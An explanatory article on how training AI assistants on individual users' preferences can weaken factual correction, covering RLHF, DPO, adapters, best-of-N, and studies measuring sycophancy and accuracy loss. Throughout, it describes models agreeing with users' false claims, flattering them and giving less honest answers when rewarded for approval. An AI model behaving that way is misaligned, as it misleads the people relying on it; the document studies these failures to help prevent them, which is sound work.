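# Keeping factual correction intact when AI assistants are trained on individual users' preferences

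## What should change from user to user, and what should not?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Developers increasingly personalize these assistants, for example by having them remember a user's job or adapt to her preference for short answers. This is useful, but many people dislike being told they are wrong, and an assistant that adapts to their reactions may stop correcting them. The engineering problem is to let tone, length and emphasis vary with the user while keeping the facts the same for everyone.

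*MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that makes the distinction fairly clear. An assistant has a stored note that its user is a cardiologist. When she asks about a new treatment guideline, the note should affect the answer. The assistant can use professional terms, focus on the distinctions that matter in a clinic and skip the introductory material. She might also ask which of two treatments to give a patient, and prefer treatment A when the evidence about that patient supports treatment B. The note may still affect how the assistant talks to her, but it is not a reason to recommend A.

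A cardiologist's opinion is, up to a point, evidence about cardiology. If she mentions something the record leaves out, such as a bad reaction to B some years ago, the assistant should weigh it and may well change its recommendation. Ning and colleagues describe a narrower error, in which the assistant sides with her because of her profession and discounts the patient's own results. Claimed authority that brings no new evidence is a form of user pressure, as are insistence and displeasure.

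### Learning from comparisons

Most training on preferences starts from comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them, that is, a second model that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952, is that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

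$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, that score compresses helpfulness, honesty and other features into a single number. Suppose the cardiologist sees a technical answer that recommends A beside a layman's answer that recommends B, and picks the first. The data will contain her choice but not her reason.

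Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes three steps. Developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, fit a reward model to comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The model as it stands before this preference training is the base policy, $\pi_0$, which gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. The last step shifts those probabilities, and without restraint it could shift them a long way. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

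$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) explains that the penalty is there to keep the model's answers close to the kind the reward model learned from. There is less reason to trust the reward model's scores for answers that differ more from those.

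This problem has an exact solution, which helps in seeing what the penalty does. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take a toy case with two possible answers to the question about the guideline, both correct, one technical and one plain. The base policy gives the technical answer 20%, and the cardiologist's reward for it is one point higher. With $\beta = 2$ its probability rises to 29%; with $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 65%. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the two answers differ in their wording or in their facts.

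Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known form of direct preference training, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The solution above ties each reward to a ratio of probabilities, so one can put the ratio in the reward's place in the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. For a comparison in which the person chose $y_1$ over $y_2$, the loss is

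$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Lowering it makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with the base policy as the point of comparison.

### Routes to personalization

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another does not depend on who is choosing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call this assumption preference uniformity. They prove that when people disagree about the same pair of answers, the fitted reward model reproduces the share of people who preferred each one, so the majority's answer scores higher for everyone. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning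 from human feedback*, use a test case in which no single score can be right for all users, because half want to talk about dogs and half about cats.

Li and colleagues add that assuming all users have the same preferences may be reasonable for things like factuality and safety, but is a poor assumption for style. The cardiologist's question involves both facts and style. Pooling users' preferences would get her vocabulary wrong, but there is no reason to stop pooling them for what the answer says about treatment. However, methods that drop the assumption of shared preferences tend to drop it for the whole answer, including the facts.

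One way to personalize an assistant is to use a reward model that predicts how much a given user will like a response. Developers can train the language model against it, or have the language model write several answers and return the one with the highest score. Training a separate reward model for each person takes more comparisons than most people will ever supply, a shortage that *PersRM-R1* (2025) tries to work around. A common compromise is a single reward model that takes a description of the user as an extra input. Nam and colleagues train a summarizer to write that description in plain text, and reward it when the description helps predict the user's choices. Prediction is still hard. The best reward model reached 75.94% accuracy on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where the better answer in each pair is the one that follows the user's own criteria.

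A second approach uses one language model for everybody and adds a few parameters for each user. In the version by Li and colleagues, each user $i$ has an embedding (a set of numbers given to the model along with the prompt) $e_i = e_0 + o_i$, where $e_0$ is common to all users and the offset $o_i$ is specific to one. A new user gets $e_0$ alone. They suggest interpreting $e_0$ as what users share on topics like factuality and safety, but the formula alone does not keep factuality in the common part. Training fits the offset to one user's choices, and if those choices favour responses that agree with the user, the offset can encode that preference as easily as a preference for brevity.

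An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the main model unchanged. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a service could store adapters for millions of users and switch between them. All three routes are per-user preference optimization because they train or steer the model towards what one person prefers.

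Prompt personalization puts a user's profile, memories or past conversations in the prompt without changing the model's weights, so it works even with models that outsiders cannot retrain. When Nam and colleagues put their learned summaries in GPT-4o's prompt, its answers won 72% of comparisons against its default ones. Trained personalization needs substantial data from each user, risks overfitting to individual patterns and takes more computation than prompting, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

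Developers can also combine these routes. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) tested three across 152 value profiles: prompting, activation steering (adjusting the model's internal signals as it writes) and adapters trained with DPO. Prompting together with one of the other two fitted the profiles best. The test questions asked for advice and often had no single correct answer, so the result has little bearing on facts. Evidence about one route also may not hold for another. Deleting the cardiologist's profile removes its influence on the next answer, but a habit in an adapter's weights stays until someone retrains or removes the adapter.

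### When agreement is a mistake

Factual correction means telling a user that a claim is false or unsupported. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts or sound judgment call for something else. One form of it, inappropriate agreement, is failing to challenge a claim that warrants correction, as when the assistant goes along with treatment A. Overcorrection is challenging a claim that doesn't warrant correction, as when the cardiologist correctly points out that the assistant has misread a dose in the guideline and the assistant refuses to give way.

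Counting how often a model agrees with users lumps sycophantic agreement together with genuine agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes them by whether the user is right. Let $c$ be the user's claim, $y$ the model's answer and $y^*$ the correct answer. When the model agrees ($y = c$), the agreement is genuine if $y^* = c$ and sycophantic if $y^* \neq c$. Suppose 70 of 100 claims are true. A model that accepts all the true ones and no others agrees 70 times. A model that accepts all 30 false claims and 40 of the true ones also agrees 70 times, but it is a much worse adviser. The paper tests only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, since otherwise a model that didn't know the answer could appear to be deferring to the user.

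Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, build this distinction into their grader. It first labels the user's claim (valid, invalid, unsupported, contested and so on), then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags inappropriate agreement only when a claim needed correcting and the response failed to correct it. Strongly challenging a valid claim counts as a different fault. Their audit of existing preference data, pooled from many raters and with no personalization, shows why the labels matter. In HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons by crowdworkers, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points. This margin alone does not show a taste for flattery, because it was 14.5 points for valid factual claims, where agreeing is correct,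 and only 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. The pattern is not universal, since in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of a public website, the margin on those invalid claims was 23.4 points.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a training set of arithmetic problems in which the user always offers the correct answer and the model confirms it. The model learns to confirm users' answers in general, including wrong ones, even though every confirmation in its training was correct. This training is shared by all users, but a personalized system would gather much the same kind of data from a user who is usually right, as a cardiologist asking about hearts presumably is.

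Training models not to agree with users can also make them reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly and had a simulated user offer the right answer. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy examples, again the same for all users, accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. A measure that only counted how often the models agreed with the user would have rated this as a success.

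Politeness needs separate handling too, because personalization should be free to change tone. The grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) allow a sympathetic opening as long as the correction follows. An answer that tells the user she is right and then explains why she is wrong often counts as sycophantic, because the explicit agreement misleads. The assistant can say it sees the appeal of option A if it then recommends option B.

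### Truth invariance

The requirement that the factual content of an answer be correct and the same whoever asks is called truth invariance. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, proposed a formal version for social groups, and it adapts easily to individuals. Let users $i$ and $j$ ask the same question $x$, with correct answer $y^*$, and receive answers $a_i$ and $a_j$. Let $c_i$ and $c_j$ be the constraints that each user's preferences place on style. Then

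$$\mathrm{Truth}(a_i) = \mathrm{Truth}(a_j) = y^*, \qquad a_i \models c_i, \qquad a_j \models c_j$$

where $\mathrm{Truth}(a)$ is the factual content of an answer and $\models$ means "satisfies". Both equalities are needed. Without $y^*$, a system could pass by recommending the same wrong treatment to everybody. The style conditions rule out the lazy solution of giving everyone identical text.

The question $x$ should include any facts about the user that bear on the answer. If a patient with kidney disease asks about her own treatment, the disease is part of the question, even if the assistant knows of it only from a stored profile. She and another patient may rightly get different recommendations, because they are asking different questions. Truth invariance therefore allows an assistant to use what it knows about the user where that knowledge bears on the answer, and rules out using it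 elsewhere. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, gives the simple example of a proof that should get the same score whether the student's name is Mike or Maria.

Emphasis is a harder case than vocabulary. An answer for a cardiologist can leave out what a stent is, but leaving out the test result that counts against A would mislead her, even if every remaining sentence were true. The same document treats withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying, which seems a sensible limit on what a preference for brevity can justify. The definition also assumes that a $y^*$ exists. Matters of taste have none, and disputed claims need separate treatment.

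Developers have five broad types of safeguard for meeting this requirement. A separate truthfulness reward scores an answer's correctness alongside its appeal to the user. A constraint on personalized training sets a minimum standard of correction that the model must meet regardless of any gain in user approval. Synthetic examples of disagreement show the model conversations in which a user is wrong and the assistant says so. Safeguards at answer time, such as MemAdapter, limit which parts of a response the user's profile may influence. A deployment gate blocks the release of a model that fails a held-out test, which is one not used in its training.

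## Why can learning one user's preferences weaken correction?

A reward model fitted to the cardiologist's choices may score an answer that endorses treatment A above one that recommends B. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes what happens when developers train a language model using scores like this. The paper considers ordinary RLHF, where all users share one reward model, but its theorems hold for any fixed reward, so they also apply to a reward fitted to a single user.

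### From reward to agreement

They start from the same best policy as before, here called $\pi_\beta$, but write the factor that multiplies each answer's original probability as $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. Their $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the penalty strength called $\beta$ earlier, so a larger $\beta$ now means a weaker penalty and stronger optimization.

Take a prompt in which the user states or implies something false, and let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer endorses the false claim and 0 if it corrects it. The average of $A$ is then the probability of inappropriate agreement. Training changes it by

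$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(A,\ e^{\beta r}\big)$$

The new average of $A$ is the base policy's average of $A e^{\beta r}$ divided by $Z$, where $Z$ is the base policy's average of $e^{\beta r}$. Subtracting the old average of $A$ leaves the covariance of $A$ and the weight $e^{\beta r}$ under the base policy, divided by $Z$. Since $Z$ is positive, agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive. If the base policy agrees with probability $p$, the covariance equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $m_1$ is the average weight of the agreeing answers and $m_0$ that of the correcting ones.

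Suppose, using invented numbers, that the base policy agrees with the cardiologist's false claim about A 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. If the reward is 1 for correcting and 0 for agreeing, then at $\beta = 1$ each correction gets a weight of $e \approx 2.72$, and agreement falls to $0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 \times 2.72)$, or about 8%. Now suppose a reward model has learned the reverse from her choices, 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. Agreement rises to about 40% at $\beta = 1$ and 65% at $\beta = 2$. The base policy, including any knowledge of cardiology it encodes, is the same under both rewards.

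The factor $p(1-p)$ offers some protection. If the base policy agreed with the false claim only 1% of the time, the reversed reward would raise that to about 3% at $\beta = 1$ and 7% at $\beta = 2$. The damage should therefore concentrate on questions where the base policy was already uncertain, and where users are presumably also least able to tell that the model is wrong.

When optimization is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the change in agreement is roughly $\beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta(x)$, where

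$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid A = 1] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid A = 0]$$

This is the reward tilt, which the paper calls the mean reward gap. If it is positive, a small enough amount of optimization always increases agreement.

As optimization gets stronger, extreme rewards matter more than average ones. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreeing answers score higher on average, but a few corrections score so high that agreement falls once $\beta$ is large. The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose every correction scores 1, while one in twenty agreeing answers, perhaps an unusually gracious one, scores 3 and the rest score 0. The tilt is $-0.85$, which favours correction. Starting from 20%, agreement drops to 15% at $\beta = 1$ but climbs to 42% at $\beta = 2$, a rise that a developer who checked only the average rewards would have missed.

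Something similar happens without any training when a system drafts $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-$N$. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. Then the probability of agreement changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(A,\ U^{N-1}\big)$$

Here the number of drafts has the same role as $\beta$. Under the cardiologist's reversed reward, the system agrees with her unless every draft corrects her. It therefore agrees with her $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, of the time with four drafts, and 97% of the time with sixteen. Best-of-$N$ can use a personalized reward model without changing the language model's weights, but in this example sixteen drafts leave very little of the base policy's tendency to correct her.

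### From choices to reward

Optimization can amplify a tilt but doesn't create one, so the tilt has to come from the comparisons. Only some comparisons can produce it. When a rater chooses between two answers that both endorse A, she reveals nothing about how she values agreement against correction. The informative cases are mixed pairs, with an agreeing answer $y_1$ on one side and a correcting answer $y_0$ on the other. For the Bradley–Terry model, Shapira and colleagues summarize them in a mixed-pair bias statistic:

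$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

$B$ is the log-odds that the rater prefers agreement, averaged over the agreeing and correcting answers that the base policy tends to give. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, $B$ equals the reward tilt.

How often the agreeing answer wins doesn't determine the sign of $B$. Suppose it wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth because it is badly wrong there. The agreeing answer then wins 54% of all comparisons, yet $B$ is about $-0.09$, because the near-certain loss in the tenth pair outweighs the narrow wins in the other nine.

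Real choices won't follow the model exactly. The paper shows that $B$ still predicts a positive tilt if $B$ exceeds $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs and all those probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.22. $B$ would reach it if raters picked the agreeing answer a little over 55% of the time in every mixed pair.

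Because the reward gap is fitted to the log-odds of the choices, it can be larger for a single user than for a pool of users, which the paper does not discuss. People disagree with one another more than with themselves, so one person's choices can give more extreme odds than pooled choices, which tend to give moderate ones. If the cardiologist picks the agreeing answer 19 times out of 20, the fitted reward gap is $\log 19$, or 2.9 points. At $\beta = 1$, that gap raises agreement from 20% to 83%. If she picks it every time, no finite gap fits best, and only the limits developers place on the fitting keep the gap from growing.

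The size of the rewards also varies between users. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model that infers a user's type from a few of that user's comparisons, and found that its rewards were on vastly different scales for different users. Doubling the spread of someone's rewards has the same effect on the best policy as doubling $\beta$, so developers who use the same $\beta$ for everyone may be optimizing much harder for some users than for others.

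Poddar and colleagues replaced the raw reward with the probability that the user would prefer a response to others in the data. They did this to improve training in simulated robot tasks, but it should also help here. Because the new reward always lies between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds of agreement by at most $e^\beta$. In the illustration, this means the probability of agreement could not exceed 40% at $\beta = 1$.

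### Tilt in existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favour agreement. Their prompts came from SycophancyEval, a test set that adds a user's opinion to factual questions. In one prompt, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and suggests that it does. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and correct it. Three openly available reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

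On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers received higher rewards on average, though on most prompts the reward favoured correction. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer the assistant had already given than when the user only suggested one. All three models were trained on human comparisons and score an answer the same way for every user, so the result applies to shared rewards rather than personal ones.

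To test whether tilt predicts behaviour, the researchers split the prompts by the sign of their tilt and applied best-of-$N$ to a different language model. As $N$ grew, the model agreed with users' mistakes more often on prompts with positive tilt and less often on those with negative tilt. That model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The two instructions produce different styles as well as different content, and a reward model may score an encouraging tone higher. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. The prompts are also imperfect, since one template has the user suggest the correct answer and one printed example asks for the assistant's favourite colour.

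Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer evidence from actual training, again with a reward shared by all users. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model turn each into a grading rubric. The rubric for supportiveness, for example, rewarded answers that validate the user's views. For each value, they trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on a rubric that emphasized the value and another on a rubric that prioritized its opposite. After 10 training steps, the two groups' rates of inappropriate agreement differed by 0.34 percentage points. After 1,000 steps they differed by 2.95 points, and for all 20 values the copy trained to emphasize the value agreed inappropriately more often.

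The effect is small even though the values were chosen to produce one, and with 20 random values the differences went both ways. But the gap grew with training, as the theory predicts. A user might well put "Be supportive" in a profile, and a personalized reward model that takes such descriptions as input could apply it the same way the rubric did.

### When the person asking also grades the answer

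Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters would prefer agreement with a false claim. A rater may favour the answer that seems kinder or saves the user's face, even when she knows the user is wrong. Or the rater may hold the same false belief and pick the answer that matches it. If shared false beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is certain to hold the belief. Shapira and colleagues call this the author-coupling conjecture, and they did not test it.

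Training can increase or reduce agreement with a misconception depending on who rates the answers, even if everyone's opinions and manners stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in ten holds the misconception. Those who hold it choose the answer that agrees with it 73% of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 27% of the time. If strangers rate the answers, the agreeing one wins about 32% of comparisons, and training at $\beta = 1$ reduces agreement from 20% to about 10%. If the people who hold the misconception rate the answers to their own questions, the agreeing one wins 73%, and the same training increases agreement to about 40%.

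Per-user preference optimization is author-coupled by construction, because the cardiologist who asks the question also reads the answer, and her reaction becomes the training data. This is an inference from how such systems work, and it shares the conjecture's uncertainty. But the coupling seems hard to avoid, because a stranger's ratings of the answers she receives would not reveal her preferences. In pooled data, ratings from people who know better can outweigh hers on treatment A. A reward model fitted to her alone has no other ratings to offset hers, and it may not be able to distinguish a liking for agreement from a belief in A.

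Even if the conjecture is true, some people want to hear about their mistakes, and a reward model fitted to their choices would strengthen correction more than one fitted to pooled data. Many of a user's comparisons will also concern only wording and won't affect the tilt. Researchers could test the conjecture directly, without training a model, by having each prompt's author and a stranger rate the same mixed pairs.

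### What pooled data can hide

The audit of preference data by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is the main reason to doubt that human preferences are strongly biased towards agreement. The table gives the margins for all three of their datasets in percentage points, with a positive number meaning that people more often preferred the more agreeable answer.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
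|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall margins are modest, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The margins are often largest where the user is right. In Community Alignment, when users made invalid moral claims, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, people preferred it by 7.7 points. These results are hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that people reward flattery and models learn it from them.

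Some people may still strongly prefer agreement, because the margins are averages over everyone who contributed. Community Alignment's 1.5 points could mean that nearly all annotators are close to neutral, or that a tenth of them have a margin of +60 and the rest have a margin of −5. In the second case, that tenth would have little effect on a reward model trained on pooled data, but per-user training would give each of them a reward model that strongly favors agreement. The audit doesn't report margins for individual annotators, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

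The audit does contain a hint that the preference varies. Raters favoured validation more when the user seemed unreceptive to disagreement, for example by being defensive or treating the matter as settled. If some people are usually like that, their data would be more biased towards validation than average. This is a guess, because the audit labelled conversations and did not follow people across them.

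The comparison between datasets weakly supports the author-coupling conjecture. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, has by far the largest margin on invalid moral claims. But HH-RLHF has the larger margin overall, and the datasets also differ in their questions, their raters and the models that wrote the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no model on these comparisons, so their results don't show how much sycophancy the margins would produce. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update and linked the withdrawal to putting too much weight on short-term user feedback, which suggests that sycophancy from such feedback can be noticeable in a deployed product.

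### Honesty as a matter of taste

Some personalization benchmarks build in a preference against correction, which a personalized reward model might otherwise learn by accident. These benchmarks draw on *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset in which an AI model scored answers separately on several qualities, including honesty and truthfulness.

Poddar and colleagues simulated users from these scores because there were few large sets of comparisons from people with known, differing tastes. In their benchmark UF-P-2, one user always prefers the more helpful of two answers and the other always prefers the more honest. UF-P-4 has four users, who judge by helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness respectively. This setup makes honesty and truthfulness preferences that vary between users, like a preference for shorter or longer answers.

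To study disagreement, Poddar and colleagues removed from UF-P-2 every pair on which the two users agreed or either was indifferent, which left about 4,000 of 64,000 pairs. As a result, the user who values helpfulness prefers the answer with the lower honesty score on every remaining pair. To predict her choices perfectly, a reward model has to score the less honest answer higher every time. A model that scored the more honest answer higher for everybody would predict one user's choices correctly and the other's incorrectly. With equal numbers of each user, its accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

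An ordinary shared reward model scored 49.8% on UF-P-2, and the personalized one scored 74.8%. On UF-P-4, where the users agree on some pairs, they scored 53.5% and 61.5%. This is a clear success for personalization, but it also means that the method learned, from at most eight comparisons per user, for which users to reward less honest answers. The amplification theorem covers any trait that can be scored, so training a language model on that reward would be expected to make its answers to those users less honest. Poddar and colleagues did not train a language model on the reward. They tested only how well the reward model predicts choices.

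How bad this would be depends on what the scores measure. *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024), which also judges UltraFeedback answers one quality at a time, describes honesty as being open about what the assistant knows, and truthfulness as not stating things that are untrue or ungrounded. Its description of helpfulness also includes giving accurate information. If UltraFeedback's own scores work similarly, the less honest answer in a pair may often be overconfident rather than false. A user could reasonably want fewer hedges, but a reward that penalizes a warranted "I'm not sure" would still serve the cardiologist poorly when the evidence on A is thin.

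Poddar and colleagues warn that a personalized model could become sycophantic, and suggest letting designers name topics on which it should not adapt to the user. One of their side experiments also supports keeping honesty the same for all users. When every comparison came from the user who values honesty, the personalized reward model was 77.2% accurate and the ordinary one 77.0%, so personalization has almost nothing to add if everyone wants honest answers.

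*CoPL* (2025) also uses this design, building its dataset from UF-P-4, with each simulated user judging answers by only one attribute. On such a benchmark, a method that satisfied truth invariance would lose points whenever a simulated user preferred the less truthful answer.

UltraFeedback can be used without defining any user by indifference to honesty. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) does this by using eight existing reward models as its simulated users. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) also changed the answers. They collected eight responses to each of about 10,000 open-ended prompts from strong language models, aiming for responses that differ in style and viewpoint but vary little in misinformation. A method can then do well by learning tastes and has few opportunities to gain from preferring a falsehood. However, their simulated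 users are weighted mixtures of ten reward models and may carry over those models' biases.

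## How much accuracy and correction do personalized assistants lose?

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods of predicting what users prefer, including baselines, on three datasets, one of which is PersonalLLM. It also measures how much safety and reasoning ability a reward model loses when developers fit it to one person. This is per-user preference optimization, so the paper is a sensible place to start, although it does not measure factual correction.

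### Reward models for single users

Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, and trained it further on users' choices. They trained one version on all users' pooled choices, another on the same pool with a user ID added to each prompt, and a separate reward model for each user. The table gives the results on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

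| Reward model | PersonalLLM: safety | PersonalLLM: reasoning | P-SOUPS: safety | P-SOUPS: reasoning | TL;DR: safety | TL;DR: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| Pooled choices | 83% | 75% | 70% | 58% | 87% | 83% |
| Pooled choices with user ID | 83% | 75% | 70% | 54% | 93% | 83% |
| One model per user | 88% | 83% | 82% | 77% | 93% | 84% |

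P-SOUPS has synthetic users with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. TL;DR has five real annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts and mostly agreed with one another.

Dong and colleagues report losses of up to 20%, which they call a "personalization tax". Fitting one model per user lowered safety by at most 10 points and reasoning by at most 7, both on P-SOUPS. The pooled model, which is trained on all users together and does not personalize, did worse than the per-user models in every comparison. On P-SOUPS it lost 22 points in safety and 26 in reasoning. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from further training on narrow or contradictory data, and separating the users reduced it. Users disagree on nearly every pair of responses in P-SOUPS, so the pooled model predicted their choices no better than chance (49%). Training on data this close to noise could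 easily damage a model's other abilities.

The per-user figures are still a warning. Models that learned a consistent taste in style and expertise lost ten points on safety, even though such a taste has no obvious connection with safety. The per-user models lost nothing on TL;DR, where there was little to personalize.

These scores are for reward models of about 7 billion parameters, which nobody used to train an assistant. The detailed figures also leave out the method by Li and colleagues, which was the best at predicting preferences. More importantly, RewardBench has no user whose mistake needs correcting. A reward model could lose none of its reasoning score and still give higher scores to answers that agree with the cardiologist about treatment A.

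A direct test would train a reward model or an adapter on one person's choices and then count how often the assistant corrects that person's false claims. No published study seems to have done this, though one may exist, especially among studies of adapters and direct preference training. The closest experiments either train a model on simulated user feedback or train it to use one style with everyone.

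### Training a warmer tone

Personalization should be free to change traits like warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to be warmer also changes the facts it gives. They took real conversations between people and language models and rewrote the models' responses to sound warmer while aiming to keep the content. They then fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses. The style was the same for all users, so the study tested shared training rather than personalization.

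The test questions had checkable answers. They covered trivia, common misconceptions and medical knowledge, with 500 questions each, plus 125 on conspiracy theories and disinformation. Compared with the original models, the warm ones made more errors on all four, by 4.9 points on trivia, 5.4 on disinformation, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.43 points. (The abstract's figure of 10 to 30 points is higher than the average for any of the four tests, so it presumably describes particular models and conditions.)

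The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. Of the single additions, sadness widened the gap most, to 11.9 points across questions, while admiration or deference towards the model narrowed it to 5.24. A frightened patient who has misunderstood her diagnosis would therefore be among the people a warm model serves worst.

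Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. In the most useful control, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning on three of the models with responses rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone did not explain the warm models' errors.

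The rewriting may have softened some corrections in the training data, and the models may have learned from this change in content rather than from the warmer wording. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold responses may differ in more than warmth. This may not matter much to a developer, since a user who prefers warm answers will probably also pick some with softened corrections.

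The cold control suggests that training on tone preferences alone could break truth invariance. Suppose a service trained one adapter for users who like warmth and another for users who like bluntness, with no preferences about facts in either dataset. If the results carried over, the first group would get more wrong answers than the second. It is unknown whether they carry over to small adapters trained on a few dozen choices per user.

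### A profile in the prompt

Studies of prompt personalization come closer to measuring correction itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages in which a user makes a claim and invites agreement. They wrote the messages for 953 synthetic personas and balanced them by subject (facts, morals, the user's view of herself, her work, and the nature of AI), kind of pressure, stakes, and how open the user seems to disagreement. Fourteen models answered each message with and without personal context. In each condition, every model received the same text, so their answers can be compared directly.

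The validity-aware grader described earlier scored the answers. Three authors labeled 299 examples and discussed their conflicting labels, and the grader agreed with their majority 92% of the time. On another 99 examples that were not in its instructions, it agreed with five experts' final labels 92.9% of the time. An error rate of 7% or 8% is as large as the effect being measured, but the same grader scored both conditions, so its mistakes would mostly cancel out unless a profile made them more likely.

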